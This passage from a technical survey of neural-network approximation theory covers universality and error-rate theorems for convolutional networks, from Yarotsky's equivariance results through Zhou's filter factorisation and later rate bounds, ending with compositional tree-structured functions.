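This is Yarotsky's Proposition 3.1, which also holds for images and inputs with several channels. The filters are as wide as the input, so a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image needs 784 weights per filter. A single layer needs filters this wide because a target's output at one corner may depend on the pixel at the opposite corner.

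Shifts are convenient to average over because that image has only 784 of them and one convolutional layer handles them all. Averaging over every reordering of ten items would take 3,628,800 terms. For target functions that don't depend on the order of their inputs, Yarotsky instead builds the symmetry into the formula. The network applies the same neurons to each item, adds up the results over the items and passes the sums through another layer. These networks can approximate every continuous function of this kind.

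### Signals on continuous space

Practical convolutional networks have many layers with small filters, and their input pixels are samples of a scene that varies continuously. Yarotsky's main theorem on shifts covers both features. A signal Φ is now a function on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional space, and its square has a finite integral. The distance between two signals is the square root of their integrated squared difference. The target f maps signals to signals, and equivariance now refers to shifts by any distance, not only by whole pixels.

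No computer can store such a signal, so the network works on an approximation of it:

1. Divide space into cells of side λ and replace the signal by its average on each cell.
2. Discard everything outside a finite window.
3. Apply L hidden convolutional layers, whose filters reach a fixed number a of cells in each direction.
4. Form a weighted sum of the channels at each remaining cell, and treat the result as a signal that is constant on each cell and zero outside the window.

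The network uses no padding, so each hidden layer trims *a* cells from each side. In one dimension, suppose the grid spacing is λ = 0.1, a = 1, there are L = 10 layers, and the output covers grid points from −5 to 5. The input must then run from −6 to 6, so the network maps 121 cells to 101. Each output depends on 21 inputs, up to a distance of 1 on either side. If we halve λ but keep the same number of layers, this distance falls to 0.5. With small filters, a finer grid therefore needs a deeper network to cover the same distance.

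Yarotsky calls a map f a limit point of these networks if they can approximate it to any accuracy on any compact set of signals, however fine the grid and however large the window are required to be. This must hold for every fixed filter width. By Theorem 3.1, the limit points are exactly the maps that are continuous and equivariant under all shifts.

### Both directions of the proof

One direction of the result is that every limit point f is continuous and translation equivariant. It is continuous because the networks are continuous and approximate it uniformly on compact sets. The proof of equivariance takes any signal and any shift, and rounds the shift to the nearest whole number of grid cells. The network commutes exactly with the rounded shift, except near the edges of its output window, and a larger window moves those edges outside the region being checked. The remaining discrepancies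 come from the rounding and the network's approximation error. Both vanish as the grid gets finer and the approximation improves, so f commutes with the original shift.

To prove the other direction, we construct a network for a given continuous, equivariant f. We first replace the input by its cell averages, and average and cut off the output in the same way. With small enough cells and a large enough window, this changes the output by at most ε/3 for every input in the compact set.

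By equivariance, the output at any cell equals the output at the origin after we shift the input to move that cell there. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every cell, so we only need to approximate the output at the origin. This output may depend on the input at any distance, but a deep enough network covers so much of the input that ignoring the rest adds at most another ε/3 to the error.

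It remains to approximate a continuous function of finitely many numbers, the cell averages within reach of the origin. All but the last hidden layer copy these numbers, layer by layer, into channels at cells next to the origin. Each copy must pass through the activation function, but with the ReLU the number is easily recovered, since x = σ(x) − σ(−x). The last hidden layer and the final weighted sum then act as a network with one hidden layer, so the universal approximation theorem applies. If the output window has m cells, an error of ε/(3m) at each cell keeps the total for this step below ε/3.

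### Why the theorem is limited to compact sets

For signals with a fixed number of pixels, every closed and bounded set is compact, so restricting approximation to compact sets is a minor limitation. But on continuous space, even the set of signals of size at most 1 is not compact, and no single network can approximate every equivariant map on it.

The map that leaves each signal unchanged is a simple example of one that these networks cannot approximate. For any grid a network uses, there is a wave of size 1 that completes a whole number of cycles in each grid cell the wave occupies. Its average over every cell is zero, so the network gives the same output for this wave as for the zero signal. The correct outputs are a distance of 1 apart, so the network has an error of at least ½ on at least one of the two signals.

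A compact set of signals cannot contain infinitely many ever finer waves of the same amplitude. For any tolerance, we can choose finitely many signals so that every member of the set is within that tolerance of one of them. A fine enough grid resolves these signals, and because f is continuous, the error stays small for the signals near them. Yarotsky argues that compact sets are a reasonable model of real data, because the outputs of any continuous process with finitely many bounded parameters lie in such a set. Pictures of one object under bounded changes of angle, distance and brightness are an example.

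The network still depends on the compact set. In a signal space like this one, no sequence of compact sets eventually contains every compact set, so the theorem does not give a single sequence of networks that works on every compact set.

### What pooling changes

Pooling breaks exact equivariance because it discards positions. One layer that pools over pairs is equivariant only to even shifts, as in the earlier bump example, and five such layers are equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

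Yarotsky treats pooled networks separately. He pools by downsampling, which keeps one value in every s along each axis without taking a maximum or average. The network downsamples until one position remains, then outputs a single number. The step s must not exceed the filter width, or some inputs would not affect the output. Theorem 3.2 states that the limit points of these networks are exactly the continuous maps from signals to numbers, with no symmetry condition.

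The average brightness of a fixed square to the left of the origin is not a shift-invariant map, because it changes when the scene moves. A pooled network can approximate this map as closely as it can approximate an invariant one. Training may find weights that make the output nearly invariant, but the architecture does not enforce invariance. Yarotsky did not find a comparable network for continuous signals that returns one number and has shift invariance built in.

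The proof is a shorter version of the one for Theorem 3.1. There is only one output, so there is no need to reuse the weights across positions. The copying stage works as before because every input still has a path to the end.

### Rotations

A fine enough square grid can approximate a shift by any distance, but no square grid is symmetric under a rotation by, for example, 30 degrees. One remedy is to average a shift-equivariant network over rotations by running it on rotated copies of the signal. Yarotsky instead designed the "charge-conserving convnet", a network for flat images that needs no rotated copies.

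The network's first layers smooth the image, and the next ones compute approximate derivatives by subtracting neighbouring values. Each derivative has a whole-number charge that describes how it changes when the image rotates about the point where the derivative is taken. For example, we can combine the horizontal and vertical slopes into one complex number. Rotating the image by an angle φ multiplies this number by a phase that depends on φ and multiplies its complex conjugate by the opposite phase, so their charges are 1 and −1. Their product, the squared steepness, has charge 0 and does not depend on the direction of the slope.

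The last layers multiply and add quantities that each have a charge. Multiplication adds their charges, addition combines only quantities with equal charges, and the output keeps only those with charge 0. As the grid gets finer, the limit points of these networks are exactly the continuous maps that are equivariant under shifts and rotations of the plane.

The design is hardly practical. It uses 4/λ² smoothing layers, rounded up, which is 400 for λ = 0.1 and 1,600 for λ = 0.05. Yarotsky calls the structure "somewhat artificial" and chose it because it made the proof possible.

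### Padding, depth and channels in later theorems

Yarotsky's theorems put no limit on the number of channels. Later researchers studied how narrow the layers can be if the network can be as deep as necessary. In *Deep Neural Network Approximation of Invariant Functions through Dynamical Systems*, Li, Lin and Shen (2022) studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. When each layer makes only a small change, a deep stack behaves like a differential equation that gradually changes the signal. Their theory covers many kinds of reordering besides shifts, but its result for convolutional networks requires filters as wide as the input.

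Lin, Shen and Li (2022), in *On the Universal Approximation Property of Deep Fully Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduced the filter width to two. Their networks use periodic padding and end by pooling over all positions, for example with a sum or a maximum, which makes them exactly invariant to shifts. Residual networks can approximate every continuous shift-invariant function with one channel per layer, and plain ReLU networks can do so with two channels per layer. The same holds for shift-equivariant maps without the final pooling.

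"Channel" has a narrower meaning here than in most networks. Each layer applies its filters to a single signal and combines the results in a weighted sum, which is again a single signal. In one dimension, a layer with two channels and filters of width two therefore has only eight parameters: four filter weights, two biases and two weights for the sum.

The first step of the proof is to show that residual layers can move any finite collection of signals to new positions, provided none is a shift of another. The second step is to simulate a residual layer with plain ReLU layers. Adding a large constant to the signal makes all its values positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. One channel can then carry the signal forward while the other computes the change that the residual layer would add to it.

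To approximate every shift-invariant function, a plain convolutional network needs filters of width at least two and at least two channels per layer. With filters of width one, the network treats each entry separately and the final pooling ignores order, so it must give (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) the same output, although neither is a shift of the other. With a single channel, each plain layer turns a constant signal into another constant signal by applying one neuron, so a final sum or maximum can only rise or only fall as the brightness increases. The network therefore cannot come uniformly close to a function that is high for very dark and very bright images and low in between. Lin and colleagues state that one channel is also too few when we measure error by an average. Their positive results use an average error too, so the network may be far off on a small set of inputs.

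Many practical networks pad with zeros instead, which changes which maps they can approximate. Hwang and Kang (2022), in *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding*, proved that these networks can approximate, uniformly on compact sets, every continuous map whose output has the same length as its input, even if the map is not equivariant.

Zero padding lets the network distinguish positions in its input. Suppose an earlier layer uses its bias to produce the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The filter (1, 1, 1) turns this into (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2), because each end is next to a padded zero. Adding a bias of −3 gives (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1), which marks the two ends. Later layers can move a mark inwards one place at a time. Multiplying a signal that marks one position by shifted copies of the input can produce any chosen product of inputs at that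 position and zero elsewhere. Sums of such products are polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function.

This takes depth because filters of width three move information only one place per layer. In a signal of length d, the first output can depend on the last input only if there are at least d − 1 convolutional layers, counting the final linear one. Hwang and Kang showed that d − 1 layers are also enough when d is at least 4, if the number of channels is unlimited. A signal of length 28 therefore needs 27 layers. For length three, two layers connect every input to every output but preserve too much of the shift symmetry, so the minimum is three. If depth is unlimited, two more channels per layer than the input and output have combined are enough for a signal of any length, which means four channels when the input and output have one each.

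The table sets out the assumptions side by side.

| Edges of the signal | Filter width | Depth | Channels | Maps within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | whole signal | one hidden layer | unlimited | continuous equivariant |
| No padding, ever finer grid | any fixed width from three | unlimited | unlimited | continuous equivariant |
| No padding, downsampling | at least the step s | unlimited | unlimited | all continuous, with one number as output |
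| Periodic | two | unlimited | two, or one if residual | continuous invariant or equivariant, in average error |
| Zeros | three | d − 1 layers (d ≥ 4) | unlimited | all continuous, with output as long as the input |
| Zeros | three or more | unlimited | inputs + outputs + 2 | all continuous, with output as long as the input |

Zero padding and downsampling let convolutional networks approximate more maps because they weaken the symmetry that seems to make convolution appropriate for images. Universality is therefore not evidence that a network suits images. The networks of Yang and colleagues break the symmetry in two ways, by padding with zeros at one end and by giving every position its own weight in the final linear step.

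### Universality without rates

None of these theorems gives the number of weights needed for an error of ε. Yarotsky writes that a study of approximation rates "is not attempted in the present paper". His proof does not determine the network's size. It uses compactness to show that a fine enough grid exists, without specifying how fine, and the universal approximation theorem to obtain the last hidden layer, without specifying how many neurons it needs.

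The copying stage also uses far more channels than it needs. In the example with ten hidden layers, nine copy. Even if we ignore the activation function, each copying layer triples the number of channels for one-dimensional input, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 channels to hold 19 distinct values at each position. For a two-dimensional image, the number is 9⁹, or about 387 million. This waste doesn't affect the proof that such a network exists, but the proof doesn't establish how large the best one is.

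The rate in Yarotsky's 2017 theorem, about ε^(−d/r) weights for a function of smoothness r, applies to networks without shared filters. Combining it with the theorem on invariant maps does not extend it to convolutional networks, because that theorem covers convolutional networks but gives no rate. Lin and colleagues also leave approximation rates and the error from finite samples to future work. Rates for convolutional networks need a separate argument, such as the equivalence with fully connected networks that Petersen and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Equivalence of approximation by convolutional neural networks and fully-connected networks*, or constructions that build on Zhou's 2020 universality theorem.

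## Error rates for deep convolutional networks on smooth functions

Most known error rates for convolutional networks are proved by taking a fully connected network with a known error bound, building a convolutional network that computes the same function, and counting its weights. The proofs differ in the architectures they use to handle shared weights and in how they count weights, so two bounds that look alike can describe networks of very different sizes.

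### Filters as wide as the image

The simplest conversion is in *Equivalence of approximation by convolutional neural networks and fully-connected networks*, where Petersen and Voigtlaender use periodic padding and no pooling. Suppose a fully connected network takes a signal of length d and returns one number. As in Yarotsky's averaging over shifts, each first-layer neuron becomes a channel with a filter of width d, and the channel's value at position 1 is the neuron's output. The later layers have filters of width one, which combine the channels at each position using the original network's weights. Position 1 therefore never mixes with the others after the first layer, and its final value is the original network's output.

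For example, let the original network compute 3σ(2x₁ − x₂) + 1 from a signal of length three. On the signal (3, 1, 2), the filter (2, −1, 0) gives 5, 0 and 1 at the three positions, and the final layer maps these to 16, 1 and 4. The first value, 16, is the original network's output for (3, 1, 2), and the other two are its outputs for the shifted signals (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). Petersen and Voigtlaender extended Yarotsky's one-hidden-layer construction to any depth and counted the weights.

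The weight count covers the non-zero filter entries and the non-zero weights that combine channels. If the original network has W weights, the convolutional network has at most 2W, and the increase can be much smaller. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 78,601 weights, including biases. Its convolutional version has 78,702, although it produces 784 outputs instead of one.

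Conversely, every convolutional network of this kind is a fully connected network in which many connections share a weight. Writing out all the connections can multiply the number of weights by the square of the number of positions. For the small grey image, one weight that combines channels may stand for a filter of 784 entries, each used at 784 positions, which gives a factor of 614,656.

For a fixed image size, both factors are constants, so upper and lower bounds for fully connected networks on a class of functions carry over, with the same exponent, to convolutional networks on the equivariant maps whose first output is in that class. This is a mild restriction, because every function of the signal, symmetric or not, is the first output of some equivariant map. But with a constant of 614,656, a convolutional network could still be far smaller than any fully connected network for the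 same task, and the theorem does not show for which tasks this happens.

For a Hölder ball of smoothness r, the conversion gives an error of ε with at most cε^(−d/r) weights, where c does not depend on ε. The error is an average over the cube, not the largest error. The depth does not grow as ε shrinks, and for r = 1 it is at most 22 layers for any signal with at least three entries.

These networks, with their image-wide filters, look very different from those engineers train. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Approximation and Non-parametric Estimation of ResNet-type Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that if the original network is Yarotsky's, the number of channels grows roughly as ε^(−d/r). Nearly all the possible weights between those channels are zero, so a training procedure would have to find which weights should be nonzero as well as their values.

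### Building a long filter from short ones

Zhou (2018; journal version 2020) showed in *Universality of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a stack of short filters can replace one long filter. His networks have a single channel, and each filter has s + 1 weights, with s at least 2. Each layer pads the signal with zeros at both ends, so its output is s entries longer than its input. Zhou's convolution reverses the filter used in the earlier examples, which makes it the same operation as multiplying two polynomials.

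Suppose two neurons need the weighted sums −x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Put each neuron's weights in reverse order and join them into one filter, (2, −1, 1, 1). The corresponding polynomial is 2 − z + z² + z³, and the signal (3, 5) becomes 3 + 5z. Their product is

6 + 7z − 2z² + 8z³ + 5z⁴.

The second coefficient, −3 + 10 = 7, and the fourth, 3 + 5 = 8, are the two sums. The other coefficients mix the two neurons' weights and are not useful.

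The long filter has four weights, but its polynomial factors:

2 − z + z² + z³ = (2 + z)(1 − z + z²).

Two layers with the three-weight filters (2, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1) therefore produce the same result. The first turns (3, 5) into (6, 13, 5, 0), and the second turns that into (6, 7, −2, 8, 5, 0), with the sums in positions 2 and 4. The factor 1 − z + z² has no real roots, so two filters with two real weights each could not replace it, which is why s must be at least 2.

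The same method works for any filter. The non-real roots of a real polynomial come in conjugate pairs, and each pair gives a quadratic factor with real coefficients. Grouping the linear and quadratic factors into polynomials of degree at most s proves Zhou's Theorem C, that every filter with q + 1 weights is the convolution of fewer than q/(s − 1) + 1 filters with s + 1 weights each. The denominator is s − 1 because, when s is odd, a group made only of quadratic factors has degree at most s − 1.

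Zhou adds biases so large that no ReLU before the last layer has any effect, and the last layer subtracts the accumulated constant. The last layer also gives each neuron its own bias and sets the useless positions to zero. Since only the last ReLU makes the function nonlinear, the network in this proof, however deep, computes the same function as a network with one hidden layer.

The number of free parameters is

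W = (5s + 2)L + 2d − 2s − 1,

which grows linearly with the depth L. The count stays this low because Zhou lets the biases in each layer except the last vary only near the two ends of the signal.

Theorem A says that these networks are universal. For 2 ≤ s ≤ d, every continuous function on a compact set is a uniform limit of such networks as the depth grows. Theorem B adds a rate. Let F be a function on the whole of d-dimensional space whose partial derivatives up to order r have finite square integrals, where r is a whole number greater than 2 + d/2. Then, for L ≥ 2d/(s − 1), some network of depth L approximates F on the cube [−1, 1]^d with a uniform error of at most

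c‖F‖ √(ln L) L^(−1/2−1/d).

Here ‖F‖ is the Sobolev norm, which combines the sizes of F and its derivatives, and c is an unspecified constant independent of d. The proof starts with an existing bound for networks with one hidden layer and uses Theorem C to convert those networks into deep convolutional ones.

### A bound that appears to improve with dimension

The exponent in Theorem B is above ½ in every dimension, and Zhou drew a striking conclusion from this. With suitable filters, a network of depth about 4√d with at most 75d parameters has a relative error (the uniform error divided by ‖F‖) of at most

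(c/2) d^(−1/4) √(ln(5√d)).

This bound shrinks as d grows, and Zhou wrote that it "explains the strong approximation ability of deep CNNs".

For the small grey image, d = 784 and √d = 28. The network has depth 112 and at most 58,800 parameters, and its relative error is at most about 0.21c. Each filter has 16 weights, and Zhou's exact formula gives only 10,161 parameters.

The first problem is that the theorem requires r to be greater than 394, so the target function must have at least 395 derivatives. In a later survey, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou acknowledges that the required smoothness is large in high dimensions.

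The network is also much simpler than its depth suggests. It imitates (s − 1)L/d − 1 ReLU neurons, rounded down. With s = 15, L = 112 and d = 784, this is 14 × 112/784 − 1 = 1, so the 112 layers compute a linear function plus a single ReLU neuron. Writing that function directly takes 1,571 parameters.

Such a simple function satisfies the bound because ‖F‖ is enormous compared with the values of F. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Zhou uses elsewhere in the proof, gives |F(x)| ≤ C‖F‖ at every point, with

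C² = π^(d/2) Γ(r − d/2)/Γ(r),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For d = 784 and r = 395, C is about 10^(−329). A network that outputs zero for every image therefore has a relative error of at most 10^(−329), far below 0.21c. (The constant c cannot be small enough to change this, since the same c has to work in low dimensions.) The relative error falls with dimension because of the norm in the denominator, and the bound gives no evidence that convolutional networks cope well with large images.

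Theorem B still gives a valid rate for a fixed target as depth increases. Reducing its bound by a factor of ten takes roughly a hundred times as many layers.

### Copying deep networks and two-dimensional filters

Zhou's survey extends the factorisation to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. Each group of convolutional layers computes one fully connected layer, and downsampling then keeps only the useful positions before the next group begins. The convolutional network has at most eight times as many parameters as the original. The original's count includes every possible connection between neighbouring layers, even those with weight zero, so the bound is more useful for dense networks than for sparse ones such as Yarotsky's.

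Factoring polynomials works only for one-dimensional signals, because most polynomials in two variables do not factor. In *Approximation Analysis of CNNs from a Feature Extraction View*, Li, Feng and Zhou (2024) instead handled images by using several channels and a stride equal to the filter width. Suppose we want the weighted sum of a 32 by 32 image with a template of the same size. The first layer uses 2 by 2 filters to compare each block of four pixels with small pieces of the template. The second layer combines these results into comparisons of 4 by 4 blocks, and after five layers the single remaining position holds the full sum. Different templates use different channels. Here too, large biases keep the ReLU from having any effect, so the layers only compute linear functions.

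### Six channels and explicit weight sizes

Zhou's theorem puts no limit on the size of the weights. Each layer's biases must exceed a product of the sizes of all the filters up to that layer, which may grow quickly with depth. Oono and Suzuki note that without a limit on the weights, the approximation result cannot be used to bound estimation error.

Yang and colleagues obtained a rate with a limit on the weights. Their networks keep the signal at length d and use filters with s weights, and six channels are enough to reach the rate. The proof starts from a fully connected network with one hidden layer of N neurons and constructs a convolutional network that computes these neurons one after another instead of in parallel.

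Three of the channels compute the current neuron. Two of them carry its partial sum t between layers as σ(t) and σ(−t), so that the ReLU does not discard the sign of t, and the third shifts the input to the left. For example, with five inputs and filters of width three, the first layer computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ at position 1, where the a's are the neuron's weights, and shifts the input two places. The second layer adds a₄x₄ + a₅x₅ and the bias. In general, with d inputs and filters of width s, each neuron takes (d − 1)/(s − 1) layers, rounded up.

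The fourth channel keeps a copy of the input for the next neuron. The fifth adds up the finished neurons with positive output weights, and the sixth adds up those with negative output weights. At the end, the network subtracts one total from the other.

For fixed d and s, the number of layers and the number of weights are both proportional to N, but the constant is large. For a 784-pixel image with filters of width three, reproducing one neuron with 786 parameters takes 392 layers of 114 weights each, or 44,688 weights in total.

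To measure the size of a layer, add up the absolute values of the weights and the bias that feed each output channel, and take the largest total. Now multiply the sizes of all the layers, counting any size below 1 as 1, and multiply by the sum of the absolute output weights. Yang and colleagues require this product to be at most M. Their theorem covers 0 < r < (d + 3)/2 and filter widths from 2 to d. If L is at least (d − 1)/(s − 1), rounded up, and M is at least a constant times L^((3d+3−2r)/(2d)), then for every function in a Hölder ball of smoothness r, some six-channel network has a uniform error of at most a constant times

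L^(−r/d).

Since W is proportional to L, this is the classical exponent, without a logarithmic factor.

M can grow this slowly because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, which lets scale move from one layer to another. Yang and colleagues move nearly all of it to the output weights. The layers that add a finished neuron to a running total then have size at most 1 + 1/N, and the rest have size at most 1. Since (1 + 1/N)^N is always less than 3, the product of the layer sizes stays bounded however many neurons there are. If every layer had size 2, the product would be 2^L.

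The constant in front of M is again large, since the proof includes a factor of 3 for nearly every layer that a neuron needs. For the small image and filters of width three, these factors multiply to 3^393, or more than 10^187. The covering number bounds that Yang and colleagues use to prove an optimal regression rate depend on M only through its logarithm, and the natural logarithm of 3^393 is about 432.

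When r is above (d + 3)/2, the same construction gives an error of order L^(−1/2−3/(2d)). The exponent is slightly better than in Zhou's Theorem B, and the result requires slightly less smoothness, although the two theorems measure smoothness differently. But the rate no longer improves as r increases, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it is not optimal.

### Residual blocks

Oono and Suzuki had already obtained nearly the same rate in 2019 for residual networks, and theirs holds for every r > 0. They start from a fully connected network that is a sum of k small dense networks. Yarotsky's construction has this form, with a separate subnetwork for each term of the local polynomials. They turn each small network into one residual block, a short stack of convolutional layers that adds its result to what the network has computed so far. The blocks run in sequence, so the number of channels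 stays constant as the error shrinks.

Their theorem gives a uniform error of order k^(−r/d), up to logarithmic factors, using on the order of k blocks with on the order of ln k layers each, for a total depth of about k ln k. In terms of depth, Yang and colleagues improve the rate by a logarithmic factor and need no residual connections, but only for r below (d + 3)/2.

Oono and Suzuki count every weight, including zeros. Their residual network has about as many non-zero weights as the network obtained by combining Petersen and Voigtlaender's conversion with Yarotsky's theorem, but it does not require a search for the right pattern of zeros.

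Practical residual blocks usually have only two or three layers, while the blocks in this theorem get deeper as the error shrinks. Oono and Suzuki also proved a version with blocks of any fixed depth, using about k ln k blocks. This version requires a network that can switch off the residual connection in selected channels, which adds a set of on-or-off choices to the weights.

### The doubled exponent

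Very deep fully connected networks can reach an error of order W^(−2r/d) by packing many digits into each weight. Lin (2023), in *Optimal Approximation and Learning Rates for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, carried this rate over to convolutional networks with zero-padding and max-pooling. On a Hölder ball of any smoothness r > 0, the smallest possible worst-case error for networks of depth L lies between constant multiples of

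(L ln L)^(−2r/d) and (L/ln L)^(−2r/d).

The lower bound applies to every choice of weights, so the rate is optimal apart from logarithms. (The abstract states a faster rate, which would contradict this lower bound.)

The construction reproduces fully connected networks of width 2d + 10, using Zhou's factorisation for each layer. Max-pooling then shortens the signal by keeping one value from each group of positions. This value is the right one only if the other positions in the group hold zeros. The biases printed in the proof do not ensure this, but Zhou's biases do.

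Lin gives the number of parameters as on the order of L, which is correct for fixed d and s. For the small image, 2d + 10 is 1,578, so fully connecting two layers of that width takes 2,490,084 connections. Copying them with three-weight filters takes one convolutional layer for each connection.

Lin's theorem does not limit the size of the weights. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) shows that fully connected networks can achieve such fast rates with bounded weights. It determines the exact rate for Hölder balls under this restriction, and for r ≤ 1 that rate matches the best earlier one, whose construction used weights that grow exponentially with depth. Weights that large make the class of networks so rich that the guaranteed regression rate gets worse. This result does not automatically extend to Lin's networks, because factoring a long filter into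 short ones does not control the sizes of the short ones.

### Rates for mixed derivatives

A more recent result for convolutional networks assumes more about the target. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Higher Order Approximation Rates for ReLU CNNs in Korobov Spaces*, study functions that vanish on the boundary of the cube and have derivatives of order up to m + 1 in every coordinate at the same time. With d = 10 and m = 2, this includes a derivative of total order 30. The proof approximates the target on a sparse grid, which leaves out most of the points of a full grid, and then imitates the grid's polynomials with a single-channel network like Zhou's. With N grid points, the depth is at most of order N ln N, and the error is at most of order

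N^(−(m+1)) (log₂ N)^((m+2)(d−1)).

The power of N does not depend on d, and Li and Zhang conclude that the result mitigates the curse of dimensionality. But the power of the logarithm does depend on d. For d = 10, m = 2 and a million grid points, N^(−3) is 10^(−18) and the logarithmic factor is about 10^47, so the bound is about 10^29 times a constant and becomes useful only for much larger grids.

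Depth also understates the size of these networks. The signal gets longer at every layer, and the definition allows a separate bias at every position, so the number of weights W can grow like the square of the depth L. The error rate's exponent is then m + 1 in L but only (m + 1)/2 in W.

The table gives all the rates in terms of W, with d and the filter width fixed and logarithmic factors omitted. Petersen and Voigtlaender count only non-zero weights and measure error as an average.

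| Network | Functions | Error | Limit on weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Voigtlaender: periodic, with first filters as wide as the signal | Equivariant maps with first output in a Hölder ball, any r | W^(−r/d) | Same values as the original network, plus 0 and 1 |
| Zhou: one channel, growing signal | Sobolev, r > 2 + d/2 | W^(−1/2−1/d) | None |
| Oono and Suzuki: residual blocks | Hölder, any r | W^(−r/d) | Separate limits for filters and final layer |
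| Yang and colleagues: six channels, constant length | Hölder, r < (d + 3)/2 | W^(−r/d) | Product of layer sizes grows like a power of L |
| Lin: one channel, max-pooling | Hölder, any r | W^(−2r/d) | None |
| Li and Zhang: one channel, growing signal | Mixed derivatives up to order m + 1 per coordinate | W^(−(m+1)/2) | None |

### Why these rates show no advantage for convolution

In nearly all of these proofs, the convolutional network computes the same function as some fully connected network, usually using more weights to do so, and so the resulting error bound cannot be better than the bound for that fully connected network. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) states that every approximation theorem for networks with one hidden layer translates into one for convolutional networks. In a review from November 2026, Jiao and colleagues likewise describe the rates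 of shift-invariant convolutional networks on shift-invariant targets as analogous to those of fully connected networks.

Lin argues that the doubled exponent and an earlier result on equivariance together show the advantage of convolutional networks over fully connected ones. But the exponent comes from copying a fully connected network, so any advantage would have to come from the equivariance.

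On these function classes, a better construction could improve the error rate by at most logarithmic factors for the networks covered by Lin's lower bound. Oono and Suzuki make a similar point about learning, since fully connected networks already attain the minimax rate for Hölder classes, up to logarithmic factors.

The smoothness classes also do not depend on how the pixels are arranged. If the pixels of every input image are scrambled in the same way, a function with bounded derivatives keeps the same bounds, so the Hölder ball as a whole does not change. For any architecture, the worst error over the ball is therefore the same for scrambled images as for the originals. Short filters are useful if neighbouring pixels are related, but a rate for the whole ball cannot reflect that relationship. Oono and Suzuki suggest looking instead for targets whose fully connected networks contain repeated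 parts, which a convolutional network could store once and reuse.

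## Functions with local, compositional or low-dimensional structure

A bounded slope is a weak assumption about a function of 784 pixels, and stronger assumptions can remove the exponential growth in d. Examples are that the target combines its inputs a few at a time, that it depends on them only through a single quantity such as their distance from the origin, or that the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface. Most approximation theorems for such functions have fairly short proofs, but finding out whether images and their labels satisfy any of these assumptions is much harder.

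### A binary tree of two-variable functions

Suppose a function takes eight variables, combines them in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one number remains:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

The graph of this function is a binary tree with three levels and seven constituent functions. With d variables, where d is a power of two, the tree has log₂ d levels and d − 1 constituents. *Deep vs. shallow networks* (Mhaskar and Poggio, 2016) defines a class of such functions by requiring every constituent to have smoothness r. The matching deep network has the same tree, with a small one-hidden-layer network in place of each constituent.

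A 1996 theorem of Mhaskar's gives the size of these small networks. A shallow network, meaning one with a single hidden layer, can approximate any function of d variables with smoothness r to within ε using on the order of ε^(−d/r) neurons. For two variables, this is ε^(−2/r). Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, apply the theorem to each constituent separately, so the whole tree needs on the order of

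(d − 1)ε^(−2/r)

neurons. The dimension d has moved out of the exponent.

This count works only if errors do not build up on the way through the tree. Let h be a constituent with exact inputs u and v. The network feeds slightly wrong inputs u′ and v′ into an approximation P of h, and

|h(u, v) − P(u′, v′)| ≤ |h(u, v) − h(u′, v′)| + |h(u′, v′) − P(u′, v′)|.

The last term is at most δ, the accuracy of each small network. The term before it is at most the larger of the two input errors, because the class limits the slopes of h. Each level therefore adds at most δ to the error, and the total error is at most δ log₂ d. The argument requires constituents with bounded slope, so r must be at least 1.

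For d = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, each constituent takes about 100 neurons and the tree about 700, ignoring constants. The shallow bound is 10⁸. Setting δ = ε/3 to allow for the tree's three levels raises its count to 6,300. With 1,024 variables, the tree needs about 100,000 neurons, or about ten million with δ = ε/10 for its ten levels, and the shallow bound is 10^1,024.

Steeper constituent functions require more neurons. If every level can double the errors it receives, the total error for eight variables is δ + 2δ + 4δ = 7δ, and in general it is (d − 1)δ. The number of neurons still grows only like a power of d, because a binary tree has only log₂ d levels. Over 100 levels, doubling would multiply an error by about 10³⁰.

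Mhaskar's theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) gives the same count for ReLU networks when r = 1 and extends the result to any graph without loops. A constituent with k inputs and smoothness r takes ε^(−k/r) neurons, and the total is the sum over all constituents, so the largest term dominates. For example, |x² − y²| takes ε^(−1) neurons when treated as a polynomial followed by the absolute value, which is a Lipschitz function of one variable, compared with ε^(−2) when treated only as a Lipschitz function of two variables.

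The network's graph need not match the target's exactly, as long as it contains the target's graph. Any extra connections add more weights to train.

### Can a shallow network do better?

The figure of 10⁸ applies to approximating every Lipschitz function of eight variables. A lower bound for that class shows only that some function in it is hard to approximate. Mhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that this function could be pathological, and it need not have a tree structure.

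Poggio and colleagues think it natural to assume that shallow networks cannot exploit a tree structure. They cite examples by Telgarsky and by Eldan and Shamir in which shallow networks need exponentially many neurons. They also prove a theorem about functions of the form f₂(f₁(x)). With N neurons, the worst-case error of a shallow network is at least of order 2^(−N/(d−1)), and that of a deep network is at most of order N^(−4/d). For d = 8 and N = 700, these are about 10^(−30) and 0.04, so the bounds allow the shallow network to have a much smaller error than the deep one.

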